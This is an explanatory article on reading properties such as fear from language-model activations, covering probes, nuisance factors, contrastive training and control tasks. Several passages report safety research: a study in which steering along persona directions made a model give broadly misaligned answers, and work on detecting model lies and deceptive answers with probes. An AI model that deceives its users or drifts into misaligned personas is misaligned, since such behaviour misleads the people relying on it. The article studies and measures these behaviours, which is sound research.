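# Contrastive training to suppress a nuisance factor in language-model activations: when it is justified

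## Reading a target from activations that also encode who the text is about

At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often use very simple tools to recover a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true or whether the person described is afraid. But activations also encode other information, including who the text is about, which can obscure the property of interest. One way to address this is contrastive training, which uses many pairs of texts to train a map that gives similar vectors to texts that share the property, whoever they are about. Simpler methods exist, and whether contrastive training adds anything to them depends on how the model encodes both the property and the identity of the person.

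### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, typically with thousands of entries in current models. An activation can depend on earlier tokens, so one near the end of a sentence can summarize the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found signs of such a summary in the LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced single activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. One group of activations whose replacement moved the answer towards "true" was at the statement's last word and the full stop.

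A *direction* is a vector in the same space as the activations, along which some factor varies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the usual way to find one, which is to take pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept and subtract their vectors. For example, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a large result for a "furriness" direction means that the model represents the input as strongly involving furriness.

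The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) describe one version, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present. They point out that a plain sum cannot keep track of order or role. "The nurse fears the thief" and "the thief fears the nurse" would get the same sum because they contain the same concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the hypothesis is a family of claims, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

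A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a factor from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. For two classes, it computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the result gives the class. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes became easier to separate linearly at deeper layers of a network. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method and its known limitations.

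Two common ways to get the weights w are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression optimises w until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, with no optimisation. The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the truth direction is not at right angles to the direction of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression then tilts w to avoid interference from that feature, so the probe can classify well even though w is a poor estimate of the truth direction.

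Probes began as a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces their move from diagnosis to safety monitoring, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that they now run in production to detect misuse. They need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes.

### Fear, and who feels it

The running example is a small grid of sentences that crosses three subjects with two states.

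| Subject | Afraid | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | The nurse was afraid as the door opened. | The nurse was calm as the door opened. |
| thief | The thief was afraid as the door opened. | The thief was calm as the door opened. |
| "I" | I was afraid as the door opened. | I was calm as the door opened. |

Fear is the target factor, and subject identity is the nuisance factor because it varies in the activation but should not affect the reading for this purpose.

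Both factors can be read from the activations of real models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion (100 topics, 12 stories per topic), averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. The "afraid" vector pushed the model towards tokens such as "panic" and "terror". Zhang and McCoy built sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations. In several open language models, linear probes recovered the subject with high accuracy from the activation at the full stop. In sentence embeddings from a smaller model, ModernBERT, swapping one subject for another shifted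 the vector by nearly the same amount and in nearly the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between shifts (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

That suggests writing the activation for one sentence as a sum:

**h = m + y·a + b_s + y·c_s + e**

- h is the activation.
- m is the average activation over the whole grid.
- y is +1 if the person is afraid and −1 if calm.
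- a is the shared target direction: what fear adds, averaged over subjects.
- b_s is the offset of subject s: what "nurse" adds whether the nurse is afraid or calm.
- c_s is the part of the target direction peculiar to subject s: how the nurse's fear differs from fear in general.
- e is noise, meaning everything else that varies from sentence to sentence.

By convention, the b_s and the c_s each average to zero over the subjects. With several sentences in each cell of the grid, all the terms can be computed from averages. The term a is half the difference between the afraid mean and the calm mean. For each subject, b_s is the subject's mean minus m, and c_s is half the subject's afraid-minus-calm difference, minus a.

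Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied the same kind of decomposition to two other factors. They split each activation into a global mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the text it came from, and a residual. They compare this to two-way analysis of variance, the statistical method for dividing a measurement between two factors. In GPT-2 the position and text parts were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. In Llama 2 the average was higher, at 0.19 to 0.32 depending on the dataset. Each combination of text and position occurs only once in their data, so their residual combines the terms that the formula above separates as c_s and e.

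The formula assumes very little about the model, because any six cell averages can be written exactly in terms of m, a, b_s and c_s. The empirical question is how large these terms are. If c_s is small, fear moves the activation in about the same way for everyone, and one direction can be used to read fear for all subjects. If c_s is large, there is an *interaction*, meaning that the direction that encodes fear depends on who is afraid.

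*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses brain recordings to check whether the direction separating two states is shared across people. For each person, it subtracts the mean feature vector in one state from the mean in the other, then averages the cosine similarity between these differences over all pairs of people. In the notation here, each difference is 2(a + c_s). An average near 1 means that people share a direction, and an average near 0 means that they have no direction in common.

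Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in dialogue, the direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn closely matched the direction for the AI assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. Generic characters gave the same pattern, which suggests that the speaker's identity makes little difference to the direction. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles. So c_s may be small if "who" means a named character and large if it means a role in the conversation.

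### Three uses, three kinds of harm

A toy case with two coordinates and two subjects shows the differences. Fear varies along the first coordinate, with a = (1, 0), and the subject varies along the second, with b = (0, 3) for the nurse and (0, −3) for the thief. Both c_s and the noise are zero. The frightened nurse is then at (1, 3), the calm nurse at (−1, 3), the frightened thief at (1, −3) and the calm thief at (−1, −3).

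**A classifier** may be unaffected by the subject offsets. The sign of the first coordinate gives the right answer for all four sentences, and would do so even if the offsets were a hundred times larger. Problems arise when subject and emotion are correlated in the training data. Suppose four in five of the afraid sentences are about the thief and four in five of the calm ones are about the nurse. The afraid mean is now (1, −1.8), the calm mean is (−1, 1.8), and their difference, (2, −3.6), points more towards the thief than towards fear. A probe with those weights scores the calm thief +8.8 and the afraid nurse −8.8, so it gets both wrong. Logistic regression would do better on these sentences because its loss penalizes each misclassification. That penalty doesn't help if every afraid sentence is about the thief and every calm one is about the nurse, because a probe can then classify them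 all correctly by subject alone.

Word-learning experiments come close to that extreme, because each noun goes with one shape and a probe for shape could score well just by recognising the noun. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) raises this concern about its own probe, which reached 99.2% on nouns from training, but rejects it because a control with shuffled labels scored 11.5%. The control shows that the probe found real structure. It is weaker evidence that the structure extends beyond the particular nouns, and the models themselves stayed at chance on new nouns.

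**A similarity search or a clustering** is much more sensitive to who the text is about, because distance counts every coordinate and has no weights to tune. In the toy case, the frightened nurse lies 2 units from the calm nurse and 6 from the frightened thief, so a search for sentences like "the nurse was afraid" returns the calm nurse first. As long as c_s is negligible, this happens whenever two subjects' offsets are more than 2a apart.

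Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, document the problem in text embeddings, where the nuisance is a document's source or language. They plotted German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases, and the axis of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. In one multilingual search task, the correct counterpart ranked first only 18% of the time. This rose to 83% after linear erasure, a fixed linear map that removes what linear probes can detect of the nuisance, so the original embeddings already contained the content needed to match the documents.

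**A claim about what the model represents** needs the most care of the three, because here a high score can mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe to identify a character's underlying emotion from fifteen options, including in dialogues where the character hides it or talks about something else. Accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% for guessing. But the natural documents that activated the probe most strongly had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that the probe may have overfitted to quirks of the training data, and they did not conclude that the model keeps a lasting record of each character's emotion.

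Marks and Tegmark also found that probes with similar accuracy can have directions with very different effects on the model. Logistic regression and the difference of means gave probes of very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They then took each method's direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations of false statements, to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat them as true. The difference-of-means direction had 77% of the full effect, and the logistic-regression direction had 13%. The two methods are therefore interchangeable for classification, but not as evidence of how the model encodes truth.

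### What "contrastive" refers to

The word has three meanings in this literature, and only one of them involves training a representation.

A *contrast pair* is two inputs that differ in one chosen factor and otherwise agree as far as possible, like the two nurse sentences in the grid. Writing such pairs does not change the model. Marks and Tegmark pair statements about cities with their negations, and one of the methods they test, contrast-consistent search, fits a probe to such pairs without using labels or changing the activations.

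A *difference of means* taken from such data is often called contrastive too, although none of the three methods below uses a loss function. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) has a "contrastive extraction" step that averages in the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) builds a "contrast vector" from nine stories per emotion, then projects out the main components of variation in 40 neutral stories. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same method, with 300 stories for each of twelve emotions, but just calls the results directions.

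A *contrastive training loss* changes the map that produces the vectors, pulling chosen pairs together and pushing others apart. *FACET* (2026), which estimates personality traits from life stories, trains a separate two-layer network on top of text embeddings for each facet of a trait, using batches of 32 pairs and a loss on the cosine distance within each pair. In the fear example, training would pull together the vectors for the frightened nurse and the frightened thief. Depending on how the pairs are chosen, contrastive training can also help create a nuisance factor. Fan and colleagues point out that developers of embedding models often draw each contrastive batch from a single source, and that different sources can end up in separate regions of the space as a side effect.

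### The remedies in order of cost

1. Balance the data and refit the probe: collect equal numbers of afraid and calm sentences for every subject, then fit the weights again.
2. Subtract subject means: average the activations for each subject over both states and take that average away from each of them, which removes b_s.
3. Erase linearly: compute a fixed linear map from the data, after which no linear probe can predict the subject.
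4. Train a head: leave the language model frozen and train a small map on top of its activations with a contrastive loss.
5. Fine-tune the model: apply such a loss to the language model's own weights.

The first three methods need labels, some arithmetic and a probe that is quick to fit. Training a head also requires choosing pairs and tuning settings, and the head's output is no longer the model's own activation. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which also affects its other uses. A researcher therefore needs to justify moving down this list.

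## When subject identity is a nuisance and when it is part of the meaning

Balancing the data, erasing subject identity and training a head all assume that the reading should not depend on who the text is about. This assumption is right for only some questions. Researchers can't tell which from the activations, because the answer depends on what they want to know.

### The swap test

Take a question, and write L(t, s) for its correct answer when the target factor has the value t and the subject is s. Subject identity is a *nuisance factor* for that question if

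**L(t, s) = L(t, s′) for every t and every pair of subjects s and s′.**

To tell which case applies, one can swap the subject, keep everything else the same, and check whether the correct answer changes. If no swap changes it, the subject is a nuisance; otherwise, the subject is part of the content. A change in a probe's output doesn't count, because a fear probe that gives different results for the nurse and the thief may just be a bad probe.

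Two other terms describe different problems. A *confounder* is correlated with the target in the data. A *moderator* changes how the target shows itself.

| Term | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | the question | "Is this person afraid?" has the same answer whoever the person is. |
| Content | the question | "Is it the nurse who is afraid?" has a different answer if the thief takes her place. |
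| Confounder | the data | Most of the afraid sentences are about the thief. |
| Moderator | how the target is expressed or encoded | The nurse goes quiet when afraid, and the thief runs. |

One factor can be a nuisance, a confounder and a moderator at once, and each role calls for a different response. A confounder calls for different data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained only on contexts where the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe could learn either one. If such a probe later scores below chance on deceptive answers, the score doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. Where labelled examples exist, the paper recommends training on both compliant and deceptive contexts.

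Removing a nuisance factor can be a mistake even when the swap test allows it, if the factor is a moderator, one that affects how other cues should be interpreted. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (2026) describes a system that recognizes emotion in speech from the words, pitch, intensity and speech rate. The system also uses the speaker's age and gender to interpret these cues, because people express emotion differently depending on both. Age and gender are still nuisances by the definition above, because the question is only which emotion the speaker expresses. In the formula for the fear grid, a moderator appears as a large c_s, the part of the fear direction specific to one subject.

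### Who is afraid, and who was hurt

"The nurse was afraid" and "The thief was afraid" pass the test when the question is whether the person is afraid. When a sentence mentions two people, the result can depend on the question. In "The nurse was calm but the thief was afraid", swapping "nurse" and "thief" doesn't change the answer to "Is anyone afraid?" but reverses the answer to "Is the nurse afraid?"

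Models can carry the information needed to answer the narrower question. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both people. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, activation of the calm vector rose in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

Exchanging the roles in "The guard hurt the prisoner" gives "The prisoner hurt the guard." Someone is hurt in both sentences, so a filter for violent text can treat the exchange as irrelevant. If the task is to identify who was hurt, the exchange changes the answer, so subject identity is not a nuisance factor.

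Despite that failure, the identity of a person in the sentence can still be a nuisance. If the question about "The visitor hurt the prisoner" is "Who was hurt?", the visitor's identity is a nuisance and the prisoner's is content. A researcher therefore has to specify whose identity to remove, because "the subject" is too vague.

### The model's own state

Some researchers read activations to find out whether a language model is itself in a state that works like fear or pain. They need to label "I am afraid", written by the model, differently from "she is afraid". A head trained to represent the two sentences alike would remove the difference they are looking for.

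The pronoun isn't enough to assign the label either. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes being in pain from attributing pain to someone else and from playing a character in pain. A model playing a frightened sailor may write "I am afraid" in the same words it would use about itself, even though the subject is the sailor.

Williams argues that the emotion vectors found by Sofroniew and colleagues lack this distinction between self and other, because the model reuses the same vectors whether the speaker is the user or the AI assistant. The vectors stayed very similar even when Sofroniew and colleagues presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. This reuse is convenient for researchers who want to detect fear in any speaker, but it means that they cannot use these vectors to learn about the model's own state.

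The evidence on pain is more mixed. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) compared sentences that describe the same pain in the first and third person, using three open-weight models. The first-person and third-person pain directions had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.73. Probes trained on one version also worked on the other, with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). But third-person pain moved activations only about half as far along the first-person direction as first-person pain did, each measured against painless sentences in the same grammatical person.

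Those cosines explain part of that gap. If both kinds of pain moved the activation by the same distance, the third-person figure would be roughly 63% to 73% of the first-person one. The measured figure was about 50%, so there is probably a real difference in strength as well. The gap would do little harm to a classifier that detects whether a text describes pain. It also doesn't show that the models represent their own pain, since "I" in such a sentence can refer to anyone.

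### False statements, mistakes and lies

Suppose a door is open, but the nurse thinks it is locked and the thief knows it is open. If either of them says, "The door is locked," the statement is false, so the speaker is a nuisance for a detector of false statements. But the speaker is part of the meaning for a lie detector, because the nurse would be mistaken and the thief would be lying. Similarly, *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that one has to establish what a language model believes before calling its false statement a lie.

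This is harder when the model is playing a character, because the character's beliefs may differ from the model's own. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines lying relative to the model's "default belief", which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if the character would believe it. This definition treats the character as a nuisance, which suits a study of what the model knows but mislabels such answers in a study of whether the character is sincere.

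Several studies suggest that models encode what someone believes separately from what is true:

- *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people in a given era believed was nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. Its authors caution that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.
- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with stories in which a character holds a false belief. Linear probes on two small models could recover the character's belief and the real state of the world separately.
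- *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tested a model that takes video as input. Linear probes could read the protagonist's belief from many of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

A contrastive objective could easily discard information about who holds a belief. If the training pairs match "the nurse thinks the door is locked" with "the thief thinks the door is locked", the head learns to keep the belief and drop the subject. Its output could still help detect that someone is wrong about the door, but not distinguish the nurse's mistake from the thief's lie.

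### Changing the subject without changing the words

Replacing "nurse" with "thief" changes both the subject and a word, so some of the resulting difference in activations may come from the word itself. A cleaner experiment keeps the text the same and changes only who the model represents as the speaker.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, does this with a method called contrastive teacher forcing. The paper investigates why training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. The method has three steps:

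1. The model answers a user's question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) that doesn't describe the speaker.
2. The model reads that answer twice. One system prompt describes the writer as dangerously reckless, and the other describes the writer as careful. The researcher supplies the answer's tokens both times, which is what "teacher forcing" means, and checks that they are identical.
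3. The researcher averages the activations over the answer in each reading and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer is the same in both readings, so its content cannot cause the difference. Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and summarized each domain's differences with four directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random ones. The directions shared across domains overlapped much less with those for writing style (0.182) and topic (0.097). In this model, then, the description of the speaker has a similar effect on activations across quite different subjects.

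The same design would work for the fear example. A model could read "I was afraid as the door opened" and "I was calm as the door opened", each once after a description of the speaker as a nurse and once after a description of the speaker as a thief. Subtracting the thief activation from the nurse activation for each sentence gives two differences. Their average estimates the difference between the subjects' offsets, b_nurse − b_thief. Subtracting the calm difference from the afraid difference and halving the result estimates c_nurse − c_thief, which shows whether the fear direction depends on the subject.

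Nadaf cautions that the two system prompts differ in wording and can differ in length, so the readings are not matched in every respect. Nadaf also cautions that the activations encode the description, but this alone doesn't show that the model would act on it.

To test effects on behaviour, Nadaf added directions extracted in the same way to the unmodified model's activations while it answered questions. The share of broadly misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the added directions increased, while a random vector of the same size produced none. This is good evidence that these directions can affect behaviour, but it comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and a contrast between recklessness and care. A separate test would be needed to show whether a model behaves differently when a speaker is a nurse rather than a thief.

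Ferrara used a different design, which reduces the problem of unmatched prompts by presenting the same 20 insults and threats in three settings. The target is the AI assistant in the first, a coworker in the second, and the user in the third, where the speaker is the user's partner. Each setting also has 20 neutral requests. Comparing the insults and threats with the neutral requests in the same setting cancels the effect of the setting's words and leaves the effect of harm to that target.

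The results depended on the layer. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, harm to the assistant moved activations furthest along the pain direction in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. In the late layers of all three models, harm to other people generally moved activations further. A measurement at one layer could therefore suggest that the model represents the assistant's pain most strongly, or that it represents other people's pain most strongly. The test is also small, with only one setting for each target.

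Another option is to keep the perspective fixed. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) extracts its emotion directions only from third-person passages, because earlier work found that role-play and first-person writing can shift these directions. This avoids the problem when comparing models, but it leaves open how well the directions work on first-person text.

### Keeping the information for later users

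One argument against removing subject identity is that someone may need it later. A company might build a fear detector whose output doesn't depend on the subject, then have to investigate an incident in which it matters which of two people was afraid. The swap test was passed for the company's original question, and that result doesn't apply to the investigator's. If the company kept only the altered activations, the investigator may be unable to recover the answer.

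The usual reply is to alter a copy and keep the original, which often takes little storage. In the model Nadaf studied, an activation has 5,120 entries. At two bytes per entry, that is about 10 kilobytes, or about 10 megabytes for one layer's activations over a 1,000-token conversation. If the company keeps the text and the model, it doesn't need to store the activations at all, because it can compute them again. The reply fails when privacy rules require the text to be deleted, when the model is no longer available, or when the company shares only the altered vectors with other users.

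It also doesn't cover removal inside a running model, where later layers receive only the altered activations. Nadaf removed the speaker directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, but the narrow behaviour the data taught disappeared too. Both results rely on the same alignment ratings, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not independent evidence of damage. Nadaf also could not tell whether the model had lost a misaligned character or the ability to represent characters at all.

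A related experiment restricted which changes fine-tuning could make to the model's weights. This lowered the score for the model's ability to portray a capable but malicious author on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while a random restriction of the same size left it at 9.56. A saved copy of the old model would restore that ability, but saved activations would not.

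## What linear separability shows

Before any contrastive training, a researcher can check whether linear probes already recover fear from the activations. If they do, fear is usually described as "linearly separable". That phrase can refer to several findings, which affect the choice of remedy differently.

### Four findings that share a name

| Finding | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
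| For each subject, some hyperplane separates afraid from calm. | The activations carry information about fear for every subject tested. | Each subject may need a different hyperplane. |
| One hyperplane separates afraid from calm for all subjects in the data. | A single linear probe can serve those subjects. | The probe may fail on anyone else. |
| The same hyperplane works for subjects absent from the training data. | A probe can read fear without knowing the subject, at least for subjects of that kind. | Subject identity may still spoil a similarity search. |
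| Hyperplanes separate the subjects from one another. | The activations carry information about who the text is about. | This information may or may not interfere with reading fear. |

The formula for the fear grid makes the differences precise. Leaving out noise, a probe with weights w and threshold t classifies both states of subject s correctly when

**w·(a + c_s) > |w·(m + b_s) − t|**

The left side is how far fear moves the subject's score from its midpoint, and the right side is how far that midpoint lies from the threshold. If every subject can have its own w and t, the condition only requires a + c_s to be nonzero. A single probe for all subjects needs one w and one t that satisfy the condition for every subject.

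Sometimes no single line separates frightened sentences from calm ones across subjects. Suppose the activation for the frightened nurse is at (1, 1), the calm nurse at (−1, 1), the frightened thief at (−1, −1) and the calm thief at (1, −1). Fear moves the activation right for the nurse and left for the thief. A vertical line can separate each subject's two sentences, but no line puts both frightened sentences on one side and both calm sentences on the other. Negation can cause a similar reversal for truth probes.

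A single hyperplane can also separate fear from its absence when subjects have no fear direction in common. Take three subjects whose fear directions are at right angles to each other and to the differences between the subjects. The sum of the three directions has a positive dot product with each of them, so a probe that uses this sum as its weights works for all three subjects. The same probe does no better than chance on a fourth subject whose fear direction is at right angles to the other three. Success on the subjects in the data is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction, much weaker than success on new subjects.

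### Four points with a dominant nuisance

A linear probe can still work when a nuisance factor dominates the activations. For example, suppose fear adds a = (1, 1), the nurse's offset is (5, 0), the thief's is (−5, 0), and the c_s and the noise are zero.

| Sentence | Activation | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened nurse | (6, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Frightened thief | (−4, 1) | −3 | 1 |
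| Calm nurse | (4, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Calm thief | (−6, −1) | −7 | −1 |

The variance is 26 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first axis accounts for 26/27 of the total. Each sentence's nearest neighbour is the other sentence about the same subject, about 2.8 units away, while the nearest sentence about the other subject is more than 8 units away. Similarity search or clustering would therefore group these sentences by subject.

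The difference of means also fails. The afraid mean is (1, 1) and the calm mean is (−1, −1), so the probe's weights point along (1, 1). With a threshold of zero, it misclassifies the frightened thief and the calm nurse, so it scores 50%. Moving the threshold raises the score to 75% at best. These data are balanced, unlike the earlier example in which most of the afraid sentences were about the thief, and the difference of means finds the true fear direction. It fails because that direction is not orthogonal to the one along which the subjects differ.

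A probe with weights (0, 1) scores 100%. It ignores the first axis, where the subjects differ, and uses the part of fear that lies outside that axis. Logistic regression can find such weights without any change to the activations. Whitening the data or projecting out the subject axis would also correct the difference-of-means direction.

As in the earlier toy case, the size of the subject offsets does not affect this probe, but the direction of fear does. If a were (1, 0), all four points would lie on one line in the order calm, afraid, calm, afraid, and no threshold could separate the two states. If the c_s are zero, one hyperplane separates the states for all subjects whenever part of a lies outside the space that the subject offsets span. Three subjects' offsets span at most two dimensions, so in an activation with thousands of entries, part of a usually lies outside that space. Whether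 that part is large enough to stand out from the noise has to be tested.

### How much of the activation a factor explains

A probe's accuracy at identifying the subject does not show whether the subject dominates the activations, as it does in these four points. To measure that, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) introduced the *encoding probe* in *Beyond Decodability*. An ordinary probe predicts a factor from the activation, whereas the encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activation from a set of known factors. The researchers fit it with all the factors, refit it without one, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises on test data.

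In the four-point example, subject and state together predict every point exactly, so the unexplained variance is zero. A regression on state alone predicts (1, 1) for afraid and (−1, −1) for calm, which leaves 25 of the 27 units of variance unexplained. A regression on subject alone leaves 2 units unexplained. Ordinary probes would score 100% on both factors, so their accuracy would not show this difference.

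Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model that computes an activation for each short frame of a recording. Their factors were the speaker's identity, acoustic measurements such as pitch, and phones (speech sounds). Ordinary linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer, and the phone with 70.3%. In the encoding probe, however, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out either the acoustic or the phonetic factors, so by this measure the speaker shapes the activations less than the phone does.

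Fine-tuning the model for speech recognition reduced the speaker's contribution further. Fine-tuning it to identify speakers increased that contribution, and in the top layers the speaker then accounted for almost all of the variance that the regression could explain. Even there, a linear probe recovered phones at above the baseline rate. A linear probe can therefore recover a factor that explains a negligible part of the activation's variance.

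A nuisance factor's share of the variance therefore matters much more for a similarity search than for a linear probe.

In the encoding probe, factors described by more numbers tend to explain more. When Shen and colleagues compressed their vocabulary features from 100 dimensions to 25, the features kept only about 57% of their measured contribution. Comparing one factor across models is therefore safer than ranking different factors within one model. The regression also has no interaction terms, so it cannot measure c_s. Because every test speaker also appears in the training data, the results do not extend to new voices. The speaker experiment used only speech models, so it does not show how large a share subject identity has in a text model.

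### Perfect separation by chance

A probe can separate every sentence in its training data and still have learned nothing about fear. Cover (1964) explained why in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which counts the ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points into two classes. The count assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. For n points in d dimensions, the number of possible splits is

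**N(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]**

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1, and is zero when k is larger than n−1.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives the formula by adding one point to a set of n points. For some splits of the old points, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. Shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these splits produces two new ones. Every other split produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so N(n, d−1) splits produce two. This gives N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

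When n is at most d + 1, the sum contains every term and N equals 2ⁿ, the number of ways to label n points with two classes, so a hyperplane can produce any labelling. In a plane, a line can split three points in all 8 ways, but it can split four points in only 14 of 16. For the corners of a square, the two impossible splits put opposite corners together, as in the example where fear moved the nurse and the thief in opposite directions.

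A typical activation might have 4,096 entries. If the activations for 500 sentences are in general position in that space, a hyperplane can separate them perfectly for any assignment of two labels, even one made by tossing a coin. Perfectly separating these sentences by whether they are labeled as fearful is therefore no evidence that the activations encode fear.

Separation is more informative with more data, but the amount needed is large. A hyperplane can produce exactly half of all labellings when n = 2(d + 1), which here is 8,194 sentences. Nearly all labellings are separable at 7,800 sentences and almost none at 8,600. Real activations may have fewer effective dimensions, particularly if the sentences come from a few templates, and fewer sentences would then be enough.

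Cover also showed that separating the training points doesn't always settle how to classify a new one. With 500 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplanes that fit all 500 classify a new sentence as afraid, while others classify it as calm. Even with ten times as many points as dimensions, about one new point in nine remains ambiguous if the labels are random. Real classes can do better because their members may cluster together, a possibility Cover left aside. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to test the probe on held-out data.

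### Control tasks with random labels

Testing on new sentences rules out a purely coincidental fit. But if the new sentences are about the same subjects, a probe may still succeed by recognising the subject and returning its label from training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure this kind of memorisation.

Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, it was tagged as a verb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

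A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorize. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

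Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut.

Each word must have a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If a researcher instead reshuffles the labels for each sentence, any probe will have no rule to memorize and will perform at chance on new sentences.

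In the fear example, the simplest control is to assign each subject a random label, train the probe to predict it, and test the probe on new sentences about the same subjects. A high score on this control means that the probe can easily tell subjects apart. If some subjects are afraid more often than others, a high score for fear is then only weak evidence that the probe detects fear.

A second control addresses whether the subjects share a fear direction. The researcher picks half of the subjects at random, swaps their afraid and calm labels, and trains a new probe. If the c_s are negligible, this probe should do poorly on new sentences, because w·a would have to be positive for some subjects and negative for others. If it does well, the activations contain subject-specific fear directions strong enough for a probe to use. The original probe's success on those subjects would then be poor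 evidence for a shared direction.

### Testing on subjects the probe has never seen

The held-out-subject test is more direct. The researcher trains the probe on some subjects and scores it only on others, so memorizing labels for particular subjects cannot improve its score. The researcher should also choose the layer, the threshold and any other settings using only the training subjects, or information about the test subjects gets into the probe.

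In the four-point example, this test can detect an error that no number of extra sentences about the nurse and the thief would reveal. If we add a surgeon whose offset is (20, 0), the probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of zero scores the frightened surgeon 1 and the calm one −1, so it classifies both correctly. If the surgeon's offset is (0, 3) instead, the scores are 4 and 2, so the probe classifies the surgeon as afraid in both cases.

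In that second case, the frightened surgeon still scores higher than the calm one. For each new subject, it therefore helps to report both the accuracy at the fixed threshold and how well the scores rank afraid sentences above calm ones. Good ranking with poor accuracy suggests that the subject's offset b_s is the problem. Poor ranking suggests that the problem is c_s, if the sentences are otherwise comparable, and subtracting subject means would not fix it.

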